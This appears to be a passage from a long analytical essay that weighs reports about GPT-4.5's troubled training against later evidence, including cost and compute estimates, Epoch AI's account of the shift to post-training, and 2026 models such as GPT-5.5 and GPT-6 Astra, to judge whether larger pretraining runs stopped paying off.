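The recording supports the Journal's chronology. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes the team saying the project began "basically two years ago or so", when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team said preparation took about a year before the run. Counting back from April 2025, work began in the spring of 2023 and the run in the spring of 2024. The Journal had reported more than 18 months of work by December 2024 and a run that started in May.

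The year of preparation included "a number of very large de-risking runs", as quoted by Lockwood, which test whether a new technique still works at a larger scale. According to *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026), the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which was known to be stable, and added new features one at a time. Some improvements that looked promising in small experiments disappeared or reversed in bigger ones. The Information reported that the sparse design of Arrakis had failed in this way.

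The main run took hundreds of people and, in the team's words, almost all of OpenAI's effort. It began with many problems unsolved. Hardware failures were most frequent early on, while the equipment was new, and the large number of chips made them more frequent still. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure about every four and a half hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. Because the chips work in step, a single failure can interrupt all of them.

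One fault took the engineers a long time to find. The run crashed rarely, perhaps once in a hundred or a thousand steps, and the team was also chasing several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When the team voted on the most likely cause, the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in the function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Certain data sent the function down a rarely used path in the code, where it read the wrong part of memory. Correcting the bug fixed all the symptoms.

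Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to finish on the team's status tracker had gone from "two years to something tangible" as engineers fixed problems. Some changes during the run also helped more than the team had expected. That is an encouraging sign for the more varied data that, according to the Journal, researchers added partway through, but the helpful changes may have had nothing to do with data.

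The team treated all this trouble as normal. One member guessed that a run looked really bad and then turned out fine about half the time. This is a reason to be cautious about any anonymous description of an unfinished run, since an employee who saw it in a bad week could honestly report a failure that the engineers later fixed.

The main disagreement is over the result. The Journal's sources described a disappointment, whereas the team said it had set out to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and had succeeded, according to both Hamamoto and ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025). "Ten times smarter" most plausibly means as good as a model made with GPT-4's methods and ten times the compute, since a test score of 50 per cent cannot rise tenfold. The Chinchilla formula predicts only a modest gain from that much extra compute, so a run could meet the team's aim and still disappoint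 people hoping for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The team also said that scaling laws still held and would probably continue to hold for a long time. It had a good way to check, because OpenAI measures how well a model predicts the company's own private code, which cannot have been in the training data. Outside critics lacked this measure of prediction error. But OpenAI published neither the forecast nor the result, so outsiders have only the word of employees in a company video. They also have only Chen's word for his statement on launch day that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm".

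The recording and the release partly confirm the second claim, that at least two large runs fell short of hopes. OpenAI carried out several large runs, and it is plausible that the results disappointed the company, since Orion was released under a lesser name than GPT-5 and compared poorly with reasoning models. Nobody at OpenAI has said on the record that two attempts at GPT-5 failed. If Arrakis was one of the de-risking runs, its poor result was the kind of problem those runs are meant to reveal.

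### Compute and cost

OpenAI has not disclosed what it spent on training GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost from three quantities, giving for each a low value and a high value that it considered 80 per cent likely to contain the truth:

- between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona
- between 90 and 165 days of training, probably from May to September 2024
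- between $1.50 and $3 to rent one chip for an hour.

The geometric means of the three ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. Multiplying them gives 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. If the three uncertainties are independent and roughly symmetrical in proportion, there is an 80 per cent chance that the total cost is between about $200 million and $750 million.

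Epoch's other figures fall within that range. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch used $200 million as a round, illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining cost, but also wrote that the cost was probably slightly below the roughly $500 million spent on Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI.

The Journal's estimate of half a billion dollars was for a six-month run. At Epoch's middle values for chips and price, six months would cost about $590 million. The close match partly confirms the fourth claim, but only OpenAI and Microsoft know the actual bill. Epoch's estimate also leaves out the de-risking runs. Epoch put OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final runs of released models. Orion's full cost was therefore higher than that of its last run, perhaps by a lot.

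Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute vary more. Karpathy wrote that it had ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and Interconnects got the same ratio by guessing that it had five times the parameters and twice the data. Epoch's hardware figures give a similar ratio. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if the run used a third of that capacity, 185 million chip-hours come to 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the outside estimates for GPT-4. The lowest and highest values for chips and days give totals of 1 × 10²⁶ and almost 5 × 10²⁶.

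A separate list by Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training compute at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, three times GPT-4's total. Epoch marked this figure as imprecise and apparently inferred it from how much compute other models had needed to match GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also underestimates the compute of any model that scores poorly for the amount used, so the figure may reflect GPT-4.5's benchmark performance more than its training.

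### Whether data was the constraint

The team came closest to repeating the Journal's sources when it discussed data. One member said that OpenAI had been limited mainly by compute until GPT-4, but that starting with GPT-4.5 it was "much more data bound" for "some aspects of the data". Altman concluded that OpenAI was no longer short of compute for the best models it could produce.

That remark doesn't contradict the chip shortage Altman had described six weeks earlier. In February, OpenAI lacked the chips to serve GPT-4.5 to customers, while in April Altman was talking about what limited the quality of the next model. OpenAI could have enough chips to train a better model and too few to run it for everyone who wanted it. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* took the remark more broadly, to mean that the company was no longer struggling for computing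 power.

The system card is consistent with OpenAI looking beyond the public web for training data. It lists publicly available data, data from commercial partners and data sets OpenAI made itself, and mentions new training techniques that use data derived from smaller models. OpenAI gave no quantities for any of these.

This partly confirms the fifth claim, that the public internet did not have enough varied, high-quality data for the model. The team referred only to "some aspects", which is narrower than a general shortage. The Journal's account of repetitive data discovered during the run still depends on its unnamed sources.

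The team also gave a more hopeful view than the article of what could be done. It expected to improve data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each token, by "10% here, 20% there". Such gains multiply, so ten improvements of 20 per cent would make a model about six times as efficient. Hamamoto reports the team's estimate that people learn language with 100,000 to a million times less data than current models need. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 improvements of 20 per cent, and one member of the team doubted that present methods could close the gap completely.

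## Did later models show that bigger pretraining runs had stopped paying off?

Only later models could test the sixth claim, that bigger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains. Models released during most of 2025 seemed to support it. But starting in November 2025, Google and OpenAI released much stronger models and attributed part of the improvement to pretraining.

### The evidence for a limit

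GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI concluded that it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has disclosed neither figure. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations if OpenAI had kept to its convention of increasing compute a hundredfold with each generation. Yet GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. This is what one would expect if larger runs had stopped paying off.

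Other companies' largest models did not stand out either. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch gave Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as another example. Most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The industry's largest runs were growing about fivefold a year, which compounds to 56-fold over the same period.

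Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result while its rivals worked on better algorithms. If so, Grok 4 shows that a large run can't make up for a weaker method, but leaves open how much a large run would add to a good one.

*Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, published by The Information, reported a different disappointment. Two people involved in developing o3 said that the gains OpenAI had published in December 2024 "largely vanished" when the company turned the model into a chat version. Those gains came from post-training, so losing them is weak evidence about pretraining, though the article treated OpenAI's troubles as a sign of slowing progress across the industry. The loss counts more against the expectation that reasoning would replace pretraining as the main source of progress.

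*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2025), published by SemiAnalysis in late November, said that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "broadly deployed for a new frontier model" since GPT-4o in May 2024. This can be true despite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI finished but soon withdrew from its API. It also implies that GPT-5 was not built on a new full-scale run, which is consistent with Epoch's estimate.

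The sentence comes from a SemiAnalysis article about Google's chips, and it contrasted OpenAI with Google, which had just succeeded with Gemini 3. People who cited it as proof of a general limit left out Google's success. If Google could complete such a run and OpenAI could not, the obstacle was probably specific to OpenAI.

### Epoch AI's explanation

In September 2025, Epoch AI offered an explanation of GPT-5's smaller run in which pretraining still worked. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made post-training much more productive, so that tripling its compute helped at least as much as tripling the compute for pretraining. Epoch illustrated the effect with round numbers:

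- OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, or $202 million in total.
- With reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could give the same overall performance for $22 million.

Tripling the $200 million budget would cost another $400 million, and tripling the $2 million budget another $4 million. A company that expected similar gains from either would choose the cheaper one, even if larger pretraining runs still worked as the scaling law predicts.

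The tenfold saving is Epoch's rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. GPT-4.5's lead over o1 on SimpleQA suggests that training a model to reason does not fully replace what it learns in pretraining.

Epoch thought that applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have taken OpenAI too long, because a larger model is slower and more expensive to run through the practice tasks used in post-training. OpenAI also needed time to design those tasks, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he said "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for customers and experiments.

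GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more. Epoch expected OpenAI to spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, nearly twice the 2024 figure.

On Epoch's account, part of the sixth claim is correct, because an extra dollar in 2025 was better spent on post-training than on pretraining. If pretraining had reached a limit, developers would have had no reason to return to it, but if post-training was only cheaper, they would have a reason once its cost rose. Epoch cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training budget would take eight months to reach $200 million, the cost of GPT-4.5's pretraining in Epoch's example.

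Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of good pretraining data or of practice tasks for post-training might prevent this. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, also expected a return to scaling up pretraining. He wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning the point where each further gain from reasoning also requires ten times as much compute.

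### Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited its improvement to both pretraining and post-training. He wrote that the pretraining jump from Gemini 2.5 was "as big as we've ever seen" and that there were "no walls in sight". According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 19 of 20 benchmarks.

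Vinyals did not say that the run was larger, and outsiders disagreed about the model's size. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, inferred that Gemini 3 was a much larger model because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was very high, and accuracy rises with size among models whose size is public. Tunguz wrote that Gemini 3 had one trillion parameters, the same as Gemini 2.5. Google has confirmed neither claim.

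If Tunguz is right, the improvement came from better or more plentiful data, or from a better design, and it shows only that pretraining could still improve. Turck (2025) similarly wrote in the notes to *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead*, an interview with Sebastian Bourgeaud, one of the leaders of Gemini 3's pretraining, that the story behind the model's performance "isn't just about adding more compute". Gemini 3 is therefore good evidence that pretraining was not finished, but much weaker evidence that making it bigger was still worthwhile.

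### GPT-5.5 and Mythos

OpenAI returned to new base models in 2026. In April, its president, Greg Brockman, described a forthcoming model called Spud as "a new base, as a new pretrain" that drew on perhaps two years of research (interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). Kan, Nanos and Kruse judged GPT-5.5 "materially better at some tasks than all other models" (*The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, 2026).

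Brockman also credited pretraining with an earlier improvement. He said that in December 2025 new models went from handling about 20 per cent of a user's tasks to about 80 per cent, and that "a lot of it is about the better base models". The percentages are his impressions, not measurements. He added that OpenAI used to focus on raw pretraining ability and think less about what a model would cost to run, but had changed this over the previous two years. Orion's running cost was one of the main complaints of the Journal's sources.

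At the launch of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the last two years "surprisingly slow", Natural 20 (2026) reported. This was a notable admission, because OpenAI's chief executive had insisted there was no wall. The remark is consistent with a slowdown in base models between GPT-4o and Spud, but as quoted it refers to progress in general.

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview 16 days before GPT-5.5. Many outsiders think Mythos is a larger base model than Anthropic's Opus models, but this is unconfirmed because Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts or training compute. Fable 5, which is Mythos with stronger safeguards, scored 90.2 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, compared with 73.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 scored higher on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, with 73.7 per cent to Fable 5's 69.9. Mythos therefore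 provides little evidence either way on whether bigger pretraining runs had stopped paying off.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the best test of the sixth claim. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's architecture and said much of the compute went to safety and alignment.

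Epoch's prediction has almost certainly come true. A hundred thousand H100 chips working at a third of their capacity perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in 76 days and the highest estimate in five and a half months. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, but a site that opened in 2025 probably has faster chips than the H100, which would shorten both times.

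You had expected no run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027. A run that large would take almost six months on 100,000 chips twice as fast as the H100, so Astra may or may not have reached that size. It certainly fell far short of OpenAI's old convention, under which two 100-fold increases from GPT-4 would have meant about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or some 190 years on 100,000 H100s. Training runs have started growing again, but much more slowly than the models' names imply.

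OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. It compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering of software) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
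| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

OpenAI's largest run produced large gains in some kinds of work and almost none in others. GPQA had little room left for improvement, but the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, did have room, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on it.

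The change is much greater over a longer period. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version 14 months later. GPT-4.5 had scored 71.4 per cent on GPQA.

Astra is also far cheaper to use than GPT-4.5. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the request that cost 22.5 cents with GPT-4.5 costs 4.5 cents with Astra. This comparison somewhat understates Astra's cost, because a reasoning model writes more tokens to reach an answer. But OpenAI found that Astra solves problems in fewer written steps than Sol, and on OSWorld it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. This supports the suggestion from 2024 that a better base model might cost more per step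 but make up some of the difference by needing less reasoning.

Google DeepMind gave a similar but vaguer account of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The model scored above the company's usual trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That helps the case for scale, but "more compute" could mean more pretraining, more reinforcement learning or both.

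### Dividing the credit

To measure what pretraining contributed to a model like Astra, OpenAI would have to train four versions, combining both the old and new base models with both the old and new post-training. That is expensive, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

Even with those four results, it might not be possible to divide the gain cleanly between pretraining and post-training. Brockman told Kantrowitz that every step of making a model "multiplies" the others. Suppose better pretraining alone would double some measure of ability and better post-training alone would triple it. Together they would raise it to six times its original level, a gain of five times that level. Pretraining alone accounts for one of those five and post-training alone for two. The other two appear only when a developer makes both improvements.

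Reinforcement learning gives a concrete reason for this. If a base model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 tries, 100 attempts have about a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct solution to learn from. If a better base model solves it once in 100 tries, the chance rises to about 63 per cent. The same post-training then works on problems that were out of reach before, and one could credit the result to either pretraining or post-training.

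Synthetic data blurs the division further, because a smaller model can learn from a large model's output. Epoch asked whether the compute used to train the large model should then count towards the smaller one. The software around a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which Sol had scored 7.8 per cent, but it ran Astra with two changed settings. Franzen (2026) noted in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Nvidia had reached 100 per cent on the public puzzles in August with a system it built around a model.

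The best direct evidence comes from Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher whom Franzen quoted. Clark said the improvement from Sol to Astra was larger than the previous one, judging by tests OpenAI monitors during pretraining. These tests come before most of the post-training, so they largely separate the gains from pretraining from those of post-training. OpenAI has not published the results, and Clark did not say how much of the improvement came from the size of the run and how much from better methods.

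### Data supply

Developers have disclosed little about where the data for these models came from. OpenAI's launch page for Astra doesn't give a token count or list its data sources. Brockman said that for post-training, OpenAI had been building data and practice environments since about mid-2025 that imitate the messiness of real software projects. He said the company was also extending reinforcement learning to open-ended work, which an AI model can grade against a list of criteria.

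None of this replaces pretraining text, which Google also seems to regard as finite, judging by the subtitle of Turck's interview with Bourgeaud, *What Comes After "Infinite Data"*. Still, OpenAI found or made enough data to justify a larger run than GPT-4.5's, so it got around the shortage its researchers described in 2024, at least for one more increase in scale. OpenAI has not disclosed how much it relied on synthetic data, repeated text or more efficient learning.

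### The verdict on the sixth claim

The sixth claim was partly right about 2024 and 2025 but wrong as a forecast. Developers did shift from pretraining toward reasoning methods, and for about a year the best models came from runs smaller than the largest. But developers then went back to pretraining. Astra came from OpenAI's largest run and was a large improvement, which the company saw in tests during pretraining. This would be very hard to explain if pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024.

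Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether larger runs bring returns as good as those between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because developers keep the new models' prediction errors and costs secret. Even if the scaling law holds, each extra dollar could be bringing a smaller return, and larger runs could still be worth the money.

People who took the 2024 reports to mean that AI as a whole was stalling made a larger mistake. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, had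 predicted a best score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.
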